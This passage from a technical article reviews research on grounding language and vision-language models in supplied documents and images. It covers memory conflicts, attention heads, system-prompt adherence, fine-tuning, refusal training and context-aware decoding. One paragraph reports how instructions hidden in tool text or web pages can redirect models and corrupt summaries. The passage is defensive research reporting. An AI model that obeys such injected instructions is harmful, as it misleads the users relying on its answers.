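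The effect is much larger when the reasoning contradicts the image. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) let models reason about an image, then appended a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again" while replacing the image with a similar one that had a different correct answer. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, the largest model they tested, answered 88.8% of the questions correctly when it saw only the replacement image, but 34.1% after the swap. The swap reduced the accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL by 48.3 percentage points in its reasoning version and 17.9 in its ordinary version.

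The models could read the replacement images. When a separate user message told the largest model to look again, it recovered to 85.4% with the same reasoning still in its context, so the amount of text was not the main obstacle. The model had followed its own earlier statements over the image, even when it wrote that it would check the image.

When a model misreads an image early in a response, its text conflicts with an image that is still available to it, much as it would if the image had changed partway through. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) creates this conflict by placing a false claim about the image at the start of the model's reasoning, with a true claim and a neutral sentence as controls. According to its subtitle, reasoning models "trust what they wrote over what they see".

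Practitioners can check whether invented details cluster towards the end of long outputs, and whether a wrong answer becomes correct when a new user message asks the model to look at the image again.

### Strong memories outweigh a single sentence

A document that contradicts the prior has to compete with what the model remembers, and the model remembers some facts more firmly than others. To measure this, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, asked models each question in seven different wordings, without a document. They grouped the answers that agreed and computed the memory strength

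S = Σᵢ (Nᵢ/7) × ln(Nᵢ/7)

where Nᵢ is the number of answers in group i. The result is 0 if all seven answers agree, −0.41 if six agree and one differs, and −1.95 if all seven differ. The researchers classed a memory as strong if it scored −0.25 or higher, which requires all seven answers to agree.

They then showed each model a sentence that contradicted its remembered answer. The model could choose the remembered answer, the answer in the sentence, or "Uncertain". For all six models, the stronger the memory, the more often the model chose the remembered answer. With one sentence of evidence, GPT-4 kept its remembered answer for 50% of the questions from Natural Questions, which mostly concern well-known subjects, and for 13% of those from PopQA, a dataset that includes many obscure subjects.

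The way the evidence was presented made a large difference. The table gives the percentage of Natural Questions for which four of the models kept their remembered answer:

| Evidence | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | LLaMA 3.2 3B | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 50.0 | 19.5 | 26.4 | 2.0 |
| The same sentence three times | 17.3 | 22.1 | 11.8 | 0.3 |
| The sentence and two paraphrases | 11.3 | 9.6 | 9.4 | 0.3 |

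Repeating the sentence helped GPT-4 but not ChatGPT, while paraphrases helped both. Three sentences with supporting details were less effective and left GPT-4 at 40%. Claude 3.5's low figures do not mean it always followed the evidence, since it chose "Uncertain" for 42% of the questions when it had one sentence and for 7% when it also had two paraphrases.

These models are old, and the multiple-choice format cues the model's remembered answer by listing it. The evidence was also a bare false statement with no source, which a careful reader might reject. Well-known subjects may differ from obscure ones in ways other than memory strength, so the correlation does not isolate the effect of memory. But the paraphrasing result comes from changing the evidence while keeping the questions the same. It suggests that several passages stating a fact in different words may work better than one.

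The seven-wordings test is easy to repeat on a system's own failures. If the model gives the same answer to every wording of a question without the document, and keeps that answer even when the document is provided and contradicts it, a strong memory probably caused the failure.

### Later passages count for less

Models also use some parts of a document more than others. In *Lost-in-the-Later*, Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2025) gave six models up to 50 short factual sentences from a Wikipedia article, followed by the request "With this information, tell me about [Topic]". They split each response into individual facts and used a classifier to identify which facts followed from the supplied sentences.

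All six models drew most heavily on the first quarter of the input and least on the last. Shuffling the sentences changed this pattern by only about 5%, so early position itself seems to matter, even though encyclopedia articles tend to put important facts first. This differs from the earlier "lost in the middle" finding, in which models used the beginning and end of a long input better than the middle.

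The task probably explains some of the effect, because a general description can reasonably end before covering 50 sentences. The request also doesn't forbid outside knowledge, so a model that adds some hasn't disobeyed it. The effect may be weaker when someone asks a question whose answer is in the last paragraph of a contract.

With the longer inputs, about 70–75% of the facts in most ordinary models' English responses followed from the supplied sentences, compared with about 55% for the two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and Qwen3-235B. Tao and colleagues suggest that long, stepwise answers drift from the input, but they did not test this.

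By contrast, asking an ordinary model, LLaMA 3.2 90B, to reason step by step raised the share of facts that came from the input by a few percentage points, but its responses covered much less of the input. They were often less than half as long, because the reasoning used up much of the permitted length. Leaving out parts of the document and adding facts from memory could both matter in a summary, and they need different fixes.

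False passages had less effect in Tao and colleagues' experiment than in Li and colleagues'. When Tao and colleagues swapped names to make every sentence about a topic false, the share of the response that followed from the input fell by only 2 to 11 percentage points. One difference is that their models were given 20 consistent sentences instead of one, and no list of options that included the remembered answer.

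Newer models may handle long inputs better. *MMLongCite* (2025), a benchmark of long inputs that contain images, found that Gemini 3 Pro's performance stayed nearly constant as inputs grew, while that of open models fell sharply on tasks that required finding precise evidence. On nearly all tasks, the models' citations worsened faster than their answers. If a model's answers stay correct while its citations get worse, the length of the input may be the cause. A developer can test whether the relevant passage's position matters by moving it to the beginning and asking again.

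### Heads that carry memory and heads that carry context

In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) examined attention heads to find where in the network a model's memory overrides the document. Each layer of a language model contains several heads, which compute attention in parallel, each with its own learned weights. GPT-2 XL, one of the models they studied, has 1,200 heads.

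Jin and colleagues used prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?", and kept only the countries whose capital the model could already name. They estimated how sensitive each answer was to each attention head's output. In the middle and late layers, some heads contributed mainly to the remembered answer, "Paris", and others to the answer in the prompt, "Rome". They call these memory heads and context heads.

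This estimate mixes the influence of different heads, so they measured each head separately with a method called path patching. To find context heads, they did the following:

1. They ran the model on the original prompt and stored the output of every head.
2. They ran it on a copy in which a marker for an unknown word replaced "Rome", and stored the outputs again.
3. They ran the original prompt once more with every head fixed at its output from step 1, except for one head, which received its output from step 2.

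If the model's preference for "Rome" over "Paris" falls in the last step, the head was carrying "Rome" from the prompt to the answer.

The researchers switched off heads by setting their output to zero. When they switched off the heads that worked against the document, the average share of answers taken from the document rose from 50.3% to 88.8% across eight models. Switching off the heads that worked against memory raised the share of remembered answers from 49.7% to 93.7%. The heads therefore causally affect whether a model answers from the document or from memory. Heads found using questions about capitals also affected answers to questions about languages, countries and continents, though by varying amounts.

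The experiments used questions about a single fact and models of at most 13 billion parameters. Jin and colleagues warn that the heads may have other functions, so removing them could damage untested abilities. According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), the researchers who introduced the ParaConflict benchmark also found that a small change in how strongly the prompt contradicts memory can turn a memory head into a context head, or the reverse. Switching off a single head may therefore not steer the model reliably.

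The heads are probably part of how a strong memory overrides the document, rather than a separate cause. Most practitioners cannot inspect them, but some systems return the probabilities of the most likely tokens. If the document's answer is a close second, as "Three" was at 0.40 against 0.50 for "Two", the model has taken the answer from the document, but its memory has narrowly outweighed it.

### What a change in decoding can reach

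Decoding starts from the model's predictions, so it can help when the evidence has moved them in the right direction but not far enough. This happens when a strong memory narrowly outweighs the evidence. In one of Jin and colleagues' tests, LLaMA2-7B took its answer from a false document in only 4.0% of cases, and context-aware decoding raised this to 70.6%, so most of those documents had evidently influenced the predictions without changing the answer. Decoding can also help with fading, as long as the image still has some influence on the token that states the fact.

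Changing the decoding method cannot recover information that the model failed to take from the document. Suppose the list of World Cup wins comes so late in a long document that it has no effect, and the probabilities of "Two", "Three" and "Four" are 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10 both with and without the document. The difference between the two predictions is zero, and multiplying it by any number still gives zero. If an image is missing, both predictions come from the question alone, so comparing them does not lead the model to decline to answer. Getting it to decline requires training on examples with missing images or checking that the image is present before the model runs.

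Amplifying the influence of the evidence can also make an error worse. *Contrast Where It Matters* (2026) found that a different object in the image can cause a hallucinated answer. In that case, the image raises the probability of the wrong answer, and contrasting the model's output with its output without the image would raise it further.

Sometimes a model has the right information internally but does not output it. Cao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *When Looking Is Not Enough*, report that a model can attend substantially to an image and still drift towards a wrong answer, while the correct one briefly recovers in an intermediate layer. A decoding method that uses only the final probabilities would miss this recovery, but one that also reads the intermediate layers might detect it.

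## What system prompts and fine-tuning achieve, and why they guarantee nothing

Developers who want a model to rely on supplied evidence usually start with its system prompt. Some also fine-tune the model, training it further on chosen examples. In *DeAL*, Huang and colleagues propose relying on decoding instead. Whether they are right depends on how often each approach fails.

### The argument for controlling the output

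Huang and colleagues raise three objections to relying on training. Users want different things at different times, so one set of trained principles can't suit everyone. Some users can't share their requirements with the company that trains the model, for instance because they built a scoring program from confidential data. And a model may not respect its training or its prompt when it generates text. The last objection matters most for grounding, and the reasoning behind it has roughly four steps:

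1. Prompts and training work by changing the probabilities of a model's outputs.
2. Making bad outputs less probable does not set a limit on how often they occur.
3. A program that can score whether a text meets a requirement can steer the model towards text that does.
4. Developers should therefore impose any requirement they can score on the output itself.

The first step is true by construction, since the prompt and the weights affect the text only through the logits. The second is also true. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so pure sampling can produce any text. Greedy decoding and top-p sampling exclude improbable tokens, but which tokens are improbable depends on the prompt, and nobody can test every question and document in advance. If fine-tuning cut the probability of "Two" from 0.50 to 0.01 for the Argentina document, that would not limit its probability for the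 next document. As evidence, the paper cites earlier findings that people have made safety-trained models produce content the training was meant to prevent.

The argument makes three claims that need separate evidence: prompts fail, training fails, and decoding is better. "Fail" can mean that a method goes wrong at least once or that it goes wrong often. A single counterexample shows that a method offers no guarantee, but a developer choosing a method needs to know how often it goes wrong and what it costs. A prompt that failed once in 10,000 answers would guarantee nothing, but it might still be the best option.

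The weakness of prompts and training also doesn't show that decoding is better. Steering the output requires a reliable score, which is hard to get for grounding. A program can check exactly whether a text contains a banned word, but judging whether a document supports an answer usually takes another trained model, which can be wrong for the same reasons as the first. In Huang and colleagues' own comparison, on a small model from 2023, decoding and training were nearly level on harmlessness, training was ahead on helpfulness, and the combination was at least as good as either on both.

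Even when a rule can be checked exactly, enforcing it during decoding doesn't always work better than prompting. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had models play Taboo in Italian, a game in which the player describes a target word without using forbidden words or their derivatives. With the forbidden words listed in the prompt, Google's Gemma 3 4B followed the rules on 91.2% of 194 cards, and blocking those words during decoding raised this to 98.5%. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with reasoning, however, the rate was 97.4% with the prompt and only 92.3% with blocking. Almost all the failures under blocking were descriptions that gave away the target word, which was not on the block list.

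Decoding methods also tend to need access to a model's internals, which rules them out for many closed models (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models*). Developers who use those models have to rely mostly on prompts.

### "Answer using only the provided facts"

This kind of instruction is usually the first step in building a grounded system, and it has a large effect. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) tested it on six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models answered 125 questions from short factual statements in Wikidata, a public database. A strict prompt told them to answer "using only the provided facts", while a permissive one let them add their own knowledge. Canedo then withheld the facts or replaced them with unrelated ones, so a correct answer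 had to come from the model's memory. The table gives the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Facts in the prompt | Permissive prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.299 | 0.035 |
| Unrelated to the question | 0.231 | 0.005 |

The strict prompt cut the score by 88% when there were no facts and by 98% when the facts were unrelated. A reworded strict prompt had a similar effect, so the effect does not seem to depend on specific wording. The two prompts also differed in the answer format they asked for, which may account for some of the gap.

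A model would score close to zero here whether it declined to answer or took a wrong answer from the unrelated facts, so a low score doesn't show that it declined. Canedo warns that models don't detect when they have received the wrong facts. The study also doesn't show how much the strict prompt worsens answers when the facts are correct, because the scorer was sensitive to the difference in format.

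A removal test has to keep the instruction the same in both runs. In an early version of the experiment, Canedo used the strict prompt with the facts and the permissive prompt without them, and the facts appeared to make answers worse on questions that required several steps of reasoning. When both runs used the strict prompt, the facts helped on questions that required up to three steps, and Canedo retracted the earlier finding.

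Such instructions also have less effect in harder cases. Models often failed FaithEval even though its prompts included one, and telling models to rely on a missing image made mirages more common.

Restricting a model to a document can also make its answers more faithful to the document but less accurate when the document is wrong. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) reports that telling Qwen3-8B to answer only from a document made it rely more on the document, but also made it less able to resist incorrect documents.

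### How often models keep to a system prompt

A grounding instruction is one of many rules in a typical system prompt, and the model has to follow it even when other text in the prompt conflicts with it. No part of the software enforces the instruction. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* that models learn from training examples to give the system prompt precedence, so they can fail to do so.

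*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) reports the broadest recent measurements, from 32 model configurations tested on 2,323 scenarios in which two instructions of different priority conflict. In some scenarios, the user asks for something that the system prompt forbids. Models obeyed the system prompt in 84.6% of these, on average. In others, the user makes an ordinary request, such as a summary of recent emails, and the text that a tool returns contains another instruction. Models followed the user's request over the tool's text in 69.6% of these, on average. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%.

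The lower figure for tool text matters for grounding because retrieved documents also reach the model as tool text. Several models resisted instructions to take unauthorised actions, such as making a purchase, more reliably than instructions to change the facts in a response. An instruction hidden in a web page may therefore corrupt a summary even if the model would refuse an instruction to buy something. Adding warnings about untrusted tool text to the system prompt helped some models and not others.

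These scenarios all contain a conflict, so their failure rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. But models can also break rules without a conflict. Mu and colleagues took the system prompt of a text adventure game and added between 1 and 20 simple rules, each requiring certain words under certain conditions. The tests included no conflicting requests, attacks or long conversations, yet the pass rates of all five models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, fell towards zero as the number of rules grew. The real system prompts they collected contained an average of 5.1 such rules.

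Such a decline happens partly because probabilities multiply. If a model follows each rule with a probability of 0.95, independently of the others, it follows all of five rules with a probability of 0.77 and all of 20 with a probability of 0.36. A developer who needs a model to stay within its sources should probably keep the rest of the system prompt short.

Adherence can also decline over a conversation. *StateWise* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in 240 conversations in which the rules sometimes changed. The model satisfied 88.7% of the active rules in its first response and 65.3% in its eighth. A system prompt that instructed it to write out the current rules before each answer made this worse, because the lists it wrote were almost always wrong. Another study of long conversations, *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026), found better retention, ranging from 88.6% for logical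 rules to 93.7% for remembered facts.

Prompts can still correct much of what training gets wrong. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examined unintended habits that models pick up from their training data. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts for its Claude models greatly reduced how often an automated search found these habits, but did not eliminate them.

Training can also make models follow prompts better. Mu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on realistic system prompts and on pairs of good and bad responses. The fine-tuned model followed system prompts better than GPT-4o mini on all their benchmarks. They also tried a decoding method that compares the model's predictions with and without the system prompt and amplifies the difference. It improved the original Llama model but added little or nothing to the fine-tuned one. The benefits of the two methods evidently overlap,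 so there is less reason to use this decoding method where good training data exist.

### Instruction tuning can reduce reliance on documents

Most chat models have gone through instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on requests paired with good responses. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) found in *Context-Parametric Inversion* that models learn to use documents early in this tuning and then partly unlearn it, even though many of the requests come with a document. They fine-tuned three models from 2023 and tested them during training on questions whose documents contradicted what the models had memorized. The share of answers that Llama 2 7B took from the document rose from 30% to 60% and then fell to about 35%, while its scores on standard benchmarks kept rising.

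Goyal and colleagues attribute the fall to training examples whose answer the model already knows. For each example, training pushes up the logit of the correct token with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. Suppose p is 0.1 when only the document reveals the answer and 0.6 when the model also remembers it. The strengths are 0.9 and 0.4, so the examples that require reading dominate, and the model learns to read. Later, the probabilities might be 0.95 and 0.80, which gives strengths of 0.05 and 0.20. Now the examples with a remembered answer dominate, and relying more on memory is one way to improve on them. (The numbers are invented, but the researchers prove that this reversal occurs in a simplified one-layer model.)

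Their experiments with Llama 2 7B and the Alpaca dataset rule out two simpler explanations for the fall in reliance on documents. Memorised facts that contradict the test documents don't explain it, because reliance still fell in a test about capitals after the researchers removed every example that mentioned a country or its capital. A shortage of examples with a document doesn't explain it either, because reliance fell even when they kept only examples with a document. It barely fell when they removed the quarter of the examples whose answers the model could best predict without the document.

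Telling the model to prioritize the document did not stop the fall. Adding training documents with swapped names helped on tests with similar swaps, but not on a test that asked for an unusual ending to a famous quotation. On Alpaca, adding them also cut accuracy on SQuAD, a standard reading test with true documents, from 76% to 62%.

In *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2025), Wang, Bai and colleagues also found that instruction tuning weakens a model's ability to extract information from supplied text. They connect the loss to the chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. In the 2024 version, they report that few examples in any of the three training sets they examined depended on supplied text.

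The effect still appears in newer models. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) compared three small models with their instruction-tuned versions. They gave each model a false statement, either as one sentence ("Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball") or as a short passage with supporting detail. The table shows how often the models followed it, in per cent.

| Model | One sentence, before tuning | One sentence, after | Passage, before | Passage, after |
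|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5 | 26.3 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 64.5 | 22.0 | 100.0 | 87.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0 | 36.9 | 99.7 | 99.2 |

Tuning made the models much less likely to accept a single sentence but hardly changed how they responded to a passage. Pandere and colleagues regard this as sensible caution, since the sentence was false. But a true correction can be just as short, and a model with outdated knowledge has no more reason to accept a database line giving Argentina three World Cup wins than to accept the line about Messi.

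The direction of the effect also varies by model. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) found that tuning generally left models equally or less likely to follow contradictory context, but the tuned version of Qwen3-8B followed it 18.1% more often than the original.

### Training for faithfulness

Instruction tuning does not aim specifically at grounding, so its side effects don't show what training for grounding can achieve. *Dancing in Chains* (2024), an early attempt at such training, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model Vicuna on tasks that depend on a supplied text. The model became more faithful, but its scores for following instructions fell by 37.9%.

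*Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the design of the training matters. It examined distillation, in which a small student model learns from a larger teacher. The student, Qwen3-4B, answered questions about scientific papers, and the teacher supplied its own token probabilities for each step of those answers. The researchers then ran a swap test by editing one fact in each paper.

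Distillation raised the student's accuracy on the original papers from 49.0% to 52.4% but lowered it on the edited ones from 44.5% to 39.2%. Among questions the student answered correctly from the original paper, the share where it repeated that answer after the edit had made it wrong rose from 20.1% to 35.8%. The increase was about 5 percentage points on questions where the student's preference for the original answer, measured without the paper, was weakest, and about 20 where it was strongest.

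If each training question comes with only one document, a student that uses the document can give the same answers as one that relies on memory. Xu and colleagues paired each question with two documents that supported different answers. This lowered the rate of repeated answers to 25.9% and kept most of the gain in accuracy, but the rate was still higher than before distillation. When they also showed the teacher, but not the student, the exact passage that determined the answer, the rate fell to 14.8%, and accuracy rose to 60.6% on the original papers and 52.6% on the edited ones. All three figures are better than before distillation, so training can strengthen the use of evidence without reducing accuracy. However, this method requires someone to mark the decisive passages in the training documents.

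Fine-tuning can have side effects even when it succeeds. According to *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), fine-tuning Qwen3 models with more supporting text made them more accurate when they were later given such text, but generally less accurate when the text was missing or wrong. This drop in accuracy need not harm a system that only reports what its documents contain, provided that it declines to answer when it has none.

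### Teaching models to decline

The best evidence that training can work comes from images. Ahmed and colleagues theorize that mirages come from a gap in the training data, and they built a two-stage method called TIDE to fill it.

The first stage trains only the projector between the vision encoder and the language model. For each question, the software computes a similarity score s between the question and each of five candidate images, one of which is correct. It then minimises

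L = −ln( exp(s₀/0.2) / Σₖ exp(sₖ/0.2) )

where s₀ is the score of the correct image and the sum runs over all five. If all the scores are equal, the loss is ln 5, or 1.61. If the correct image scores 0.6 and the others 0.2, it falls to 0.43. This teaches the projector to distinguish images that fit the question from images that don't, but not what to say about either.

The second stage teaches the model how to respond. Each training question appears four times, with its correct image, a blank image, a wrong image from the same domain (such as another chest X-ray), and an image from a different domain. The model is trained to answer normally in the first case and to refuse in the other three, for example by saying that the image does not show what the question asks about. The training adjusts a small set of weights added to the language model. It used 3,000 questions from ten domains, which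 gave 12,000 examples.

Ahmed and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 questions that shared no images or wording with the training set. They applied it to ten models and repeated the training with different random seeds for three of them, which gave 15 configurations. Before training, the models treated a blank or wrong image as the right one in 45.0% to 88.2% of cases. Afterwards, the range was 2.9% to 18.1%. The true rates are probably lower, because the automated judge counted more mirages than human annotators did.

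The averages for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, over four seeds, show where the remaining errors are:

| Image supplied | Error | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Mirage | 73.9 | 0.4 |
| Wrong, different domain | Mirage | 23.7 | 3.5 |
| Wrong, same domain | Mirage | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Correct | False refusal | 2.6 | 14.8 |

A model can recognise a blank image without reading the question, and can tell that a street photograph is the wrong kind of image for a question about a lung. To reject the wrong chest X-ray, it has to detect that a specific detail in the question is missing from an image that otherwise looks right. People find this hard too. Two annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 responses to wrong images from the same domain, but on only 13 of 140 responses to blank images.

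Fine-tuning also makes the model wrongly refuse some correct images. Across the four seeds, the rate of these refusals ranged from 3.5% to 25.0%, and the seeds with the fewest mirages had the most refusals. The trade-off can be worse in other models. One training run of InternVL3-8B reduced mirages to 2.9%, the best result of all, but the model then refused 44.3% of correct images, and its accuracy on them fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. Because the refusal rate varied widely with the random seed alone, a developer has to measure it for the particular model they intend to release.

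Further experiments show that the training examples have to match the failure. Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained on correct and blank images declined to answer on every blank image but accepted 91.6% of wrong images from the same domain. Training it to refuse unanswerable questions about correct images left the overall mirage rate at 77.3%. However, the ability to decline carried over to new subjects. When the researchers left out one domain at a time, the mirage rate on the omitted domain averaged 9.0%, compared with 8.5% when training covered all ten. On MMStar, a benchmark not used in training, the mirage rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2% with no loss of accuracy.

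TIDE also did better than prompting. On a set of development questions, an instruction to abstain when the image did not support the question lowered the original model's mirage rate to 7.0%, but the model also refused to answer for 38.0% of correct images. After TIDE training, one seed had a mirage rate of 6.0% and refused for 29.2% of correct images. A separate program that compared the image with the question and blocked poor matches did about as well, with rates of 6.0% and 25.8%. However, the TIDE model correctly answered 45.4% of the questions about correct images, compared with 38.4% when the separate program was used.

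Training also worked well with an adjustment to decoding. Ahmed and colleagues lowered the logit of the token that begins a refusal, which cut that seed's refusals from 29.2% to 10.0% and raised its mirages to 10.3%. A developer can therefore adjust the balance between the two errors without retraining the model.

### Why a large reduction is not a guarantee

A measured rate describes only the inputs tested. TIDE's test used the same kinds of blank and wrong images as its training, but a system in use may receive others, such as a corrupted file or the right patient's scan from the wrong year. Ahmed and colleagues caution that the method mostly covers the kinds of invalid input it was trained on. Their mathematical proof does not guarantee that it works on other kinds, because the proof concerns the best possible model under a slightly different first-stage loss. When they trained with that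 loss directly, mirages stayed close to their original level.

A model that passes every test may still break the rules at other times. *BMMS* (2026) tested models on rules that their developers' published specifications mark as hard constraints. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, broke them in 58 of 160 tests, a Claude Sonnet model in 3 of 87 and a Claude Haiku model in none of 88. The Haiku result is encouraging, but a model that broke the rules 3.3% of the time would pass all 88 tests about one time in 20 if the tests were independent.

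The value of a reduction depends on which failures occur. Suppose a clinic sends Qwen2.5-VL-7B 10,000 questions about X-rays, and 100 of them arrive with another patient's X-ray. At the average rates in the table, TIDE would reduce mirages from about 38 to 24, but false refusals among the other 9,900 would rise from about 260 to 1,470. If the 100 images were blank instead, mirages would fall from 74 to fewer than one, with the same number of false refusals.

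The clinic's results with wrong X-rays could well be worse than this. Ahmed and colleagues chose wrong images that did not show what the question asked about, so a careful model could in principle reject them. But a question such as "Is there a fracture?" fits any patient's X-ray, and neither training nor decoding can detect a mix-up if nothing in the question or the image shows it. Software can catch the mix-up before the model runs by comparing the patient number on the file with the one on the request.

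## Contrasting predictions with and without the document

The Argentina document makes "Three" four times as likely, but greedy decoding still outputs "Two". Context-aware decoding, which Shi and colleagues proposed in 2023, amplifies this kind of shift enough to change the answer. It uses only the model's predictions with and without the document, and requires no training or information about which answer is right.

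### Deriving the formula

To produce each token of the answer, the software does the following:

1. It runs the model on the document, the question and the answer so far, which gives each token i a probability pᵢ.
2. It runs the same model on the question and the answer so far, without the document, which gives a probability qᵢ.
3. It multiplies pᵢ by the ratio pᵢ/qᵢ raised to the power α, the contrast weight.
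4. It divides every product by the sum of all the products, so that the results add up to one.
5. It picks a token from the new distribution, by greedy decoding or sampling, and appends it to both prompts.

The ratio is above 1 for tokens that the document made more likely and below 1 for those it made less likely. With α = 0 the model's predictions don't change, and a larger α gives the document more influence.

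The same calculation is simpler with logits. Let uᵢ be the logit with the document and vᵢ the logit without it. By the definition of softmax, pᵢ = exp(uᵢ)/Z₁ and qᵢ = exp(vᵢ)/Z₂, where Z₁ and Z₂ are sums over the vocabulary. The product in step 3 is then

pᵢ × (pᵢ/qᵢ)^α = exp((1 + α)uᵢ − αvᵢ) × Z₂^α / Z₁^(1+α)

The factor with Z₁ and Z₂ is the same for every token, so it cancels in step 4. What remains is

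new probability of token i = softmax((1 + α)uᵢ − αvᵢ)

The software therefore only has to multiply one set of logits by 1 + α, subtract α times the other set, and apply softmax as usual.

In the Argentina example, the ratios are 0.625 for "Two", 4 for "Three" and 1 for "Four". At α = 0.5, the products are 0.50 × √0.625 = 0.40, 0.40 × √4 = 0.80 and 0.10 × √1 = 0.10. Dividing by their sum, 1.30, gives "Three" a probability of 0.62.

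| Answer | With the document | Without the document | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Three | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Four | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

A much smaller α would have been enough for greedy decoding. The document had already reduced the logit gap between "Two" and "Three" by 1.86, to 0.22. The contrast reduces it by a further 1.86 × α, so the answer changes once α exceeds 0.12.

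Several earlier and later papers use similar methods. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015) scored replies by log p − λ log q to stop early chatbots from replying "I don't know" to everything. This ranks tokens in the same order as context-aware decoding when λ = α/(1 + α). *Coherence boosting* (2021) contrasted predictions from a full text with predictions from only its last few words. At α = 0.5, this raised the probability that a dialogue model recalled the name "Natasha" from 1.7% to 20.5%. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2023) took classifier-free guidance from image generation and applied it to language models, using the same formula with γ for 1 + α.

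### Why the method needs a plausibility cut-off

The ratio of two tiny probabilities can be very large. Suppose an irrelevant token has a probability of 0.001 with the document and 0.00001 without it. At α = 1, its product is 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, the same as for "Four", which has a probability of 0.10 in both predictions.

One such token would do little harm, since sampling would pick it about 5% of the time. But a vocabulary contains many thousands of tokens. Twenty like this one would have a combined weight of 2.0, about as much as the three real answers together, so sampling would produce nonsense about half the time. At α = 2, a single such token would have a weight of 10, compared with 6.4 for "Three", so even greedy decoding would choose it.

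Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, met this problem when they contrasted a large model with a small one. In one of their examples, a sensible continuation was "1961", but the highest score went to the token "NetMessage". Its probability was only three in a billion under the large model, but that was about 37,500 times its probability under the small one. Their remedy was a plausibility cut-off, which drops every token whose probability under the large model is less than a tenth of the most likely token's. (They call this fraction α, but it is not the contrast weight.)

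Context-aware decoding uses the prediction with the document in place of the large model's prediction. In the Argentina example, the most likely token is "Two", at 0.50, so the cut-off is a tenth of that, 0.05. This keeps all three answers and removes the irrelevant token before its ratio can affect the result.

The cut-off also protects tokens that are nearly certain with or without the document. After "unic", the ending of "unicorn" has a probability of about 0.99 either way, so its ratio is about 1. Without the cut-off, an improbable token with a large enough ratio could be chosen instead. The cut-off here is 0.099, which no other token can reach because all the others share the remaining 0.01.

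However, the cut-off limits how strong a memory the method can override. If "Two" had a probability of 0.90 with the document and "Three" had 0.06, the cut-off of 0.09 would remove "Three", no matter how much the document had raised its probability. A lower cut-off would keep "Three" but also more irrelevant tokens.

Shi and colleagues describe their method without a cut-off. For summaries they used top-p sampling, but they applied it after the contrast, when an irrelevant token may already have gained weight. They also used α = 0.5 for summaries, which reduces this problem. The irrelevant token in the example would then have a weight of only 0.01.

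### The original results

Shi and colleagues tested the method on NQ-Swap, whose documents contain a substituted answer, and on MemoTrap, in which a model must give a well-known saying an unusual ending. One MemoTrap prompt is 'Write a quote that ends in the word "early": Better late than'. The instruction is treated as the document, so the second pass omits it and contains only "Better late than", for which the likely next word is "never". The table gives the percentage of exact matches with greedy decoding and α = 1. The last column gives results for the unaltered documents.

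| Model | Decoding | NQ-Swap | MemoTrap | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 30B | Ordinary | 9.6 | 25.8 | 23.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | Context-aware | 37.7 | 50.6 | 34.0 |
| FLAN-T5 XXL | Ordinary | 73.0 | 82.0 | 85.5 |
| FLAN-T5 XXL | Context-aware | 77.1 | 88.7 | 82.5 |

LLaMA's score on the swapped documents almost quadrupled, though it still failed on 62% of them. Its score on the unaltered documents also rose by 10 percentage points, so part of the improvement probably came from getting LLaMA to answer from the document at all, rather than from overriding what it had memorized.

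The instruction-tuned FLAN-T5 improved much less and lost 3 points on the unaltered documents. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to the model's earlier training on Natural Questions.

They also tried seven sizes of OPT, an older family of models from Meta, and found that the gains on both conflict tests grew with size. Coherence boosting had shown the opposite trend, with the best weight for the subtracted prediction falling from 0.6 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.2 for the largest GPT-3 model. But Whitammer and colleagues measured whether a model could predict a word from distant text, with no conflicting memorised answer. Larger models may well be better at using long texts and also have stronger memories to overcome.

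The method improved summaries too. On news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, LLaMA 30B's score on FactKB, a classifier that predicts whether a summary is faithful to its source, rose from 76.8 to 87.8. *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization* (Xu, 2023) repeated the experiment with eight models of 3 to 11 billion parameters. On the same news dataset, FactKB scores rose for all but two of them, both versions of FLAN-T5. On another dataset, scores rose for all eight.

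Xu also asked the models to answer biomedical questions from research papers. As α rose from 0 to 0.5, the average FactKB score rose from 89.1 to 93.3, but ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with human-written references, fell from 24.0 to 23.1. The references paraphrase heavily, so an answer that stays closer to the source's wording could overlap less with them without being worse.

### Why the gains shrink, and how correct answers break

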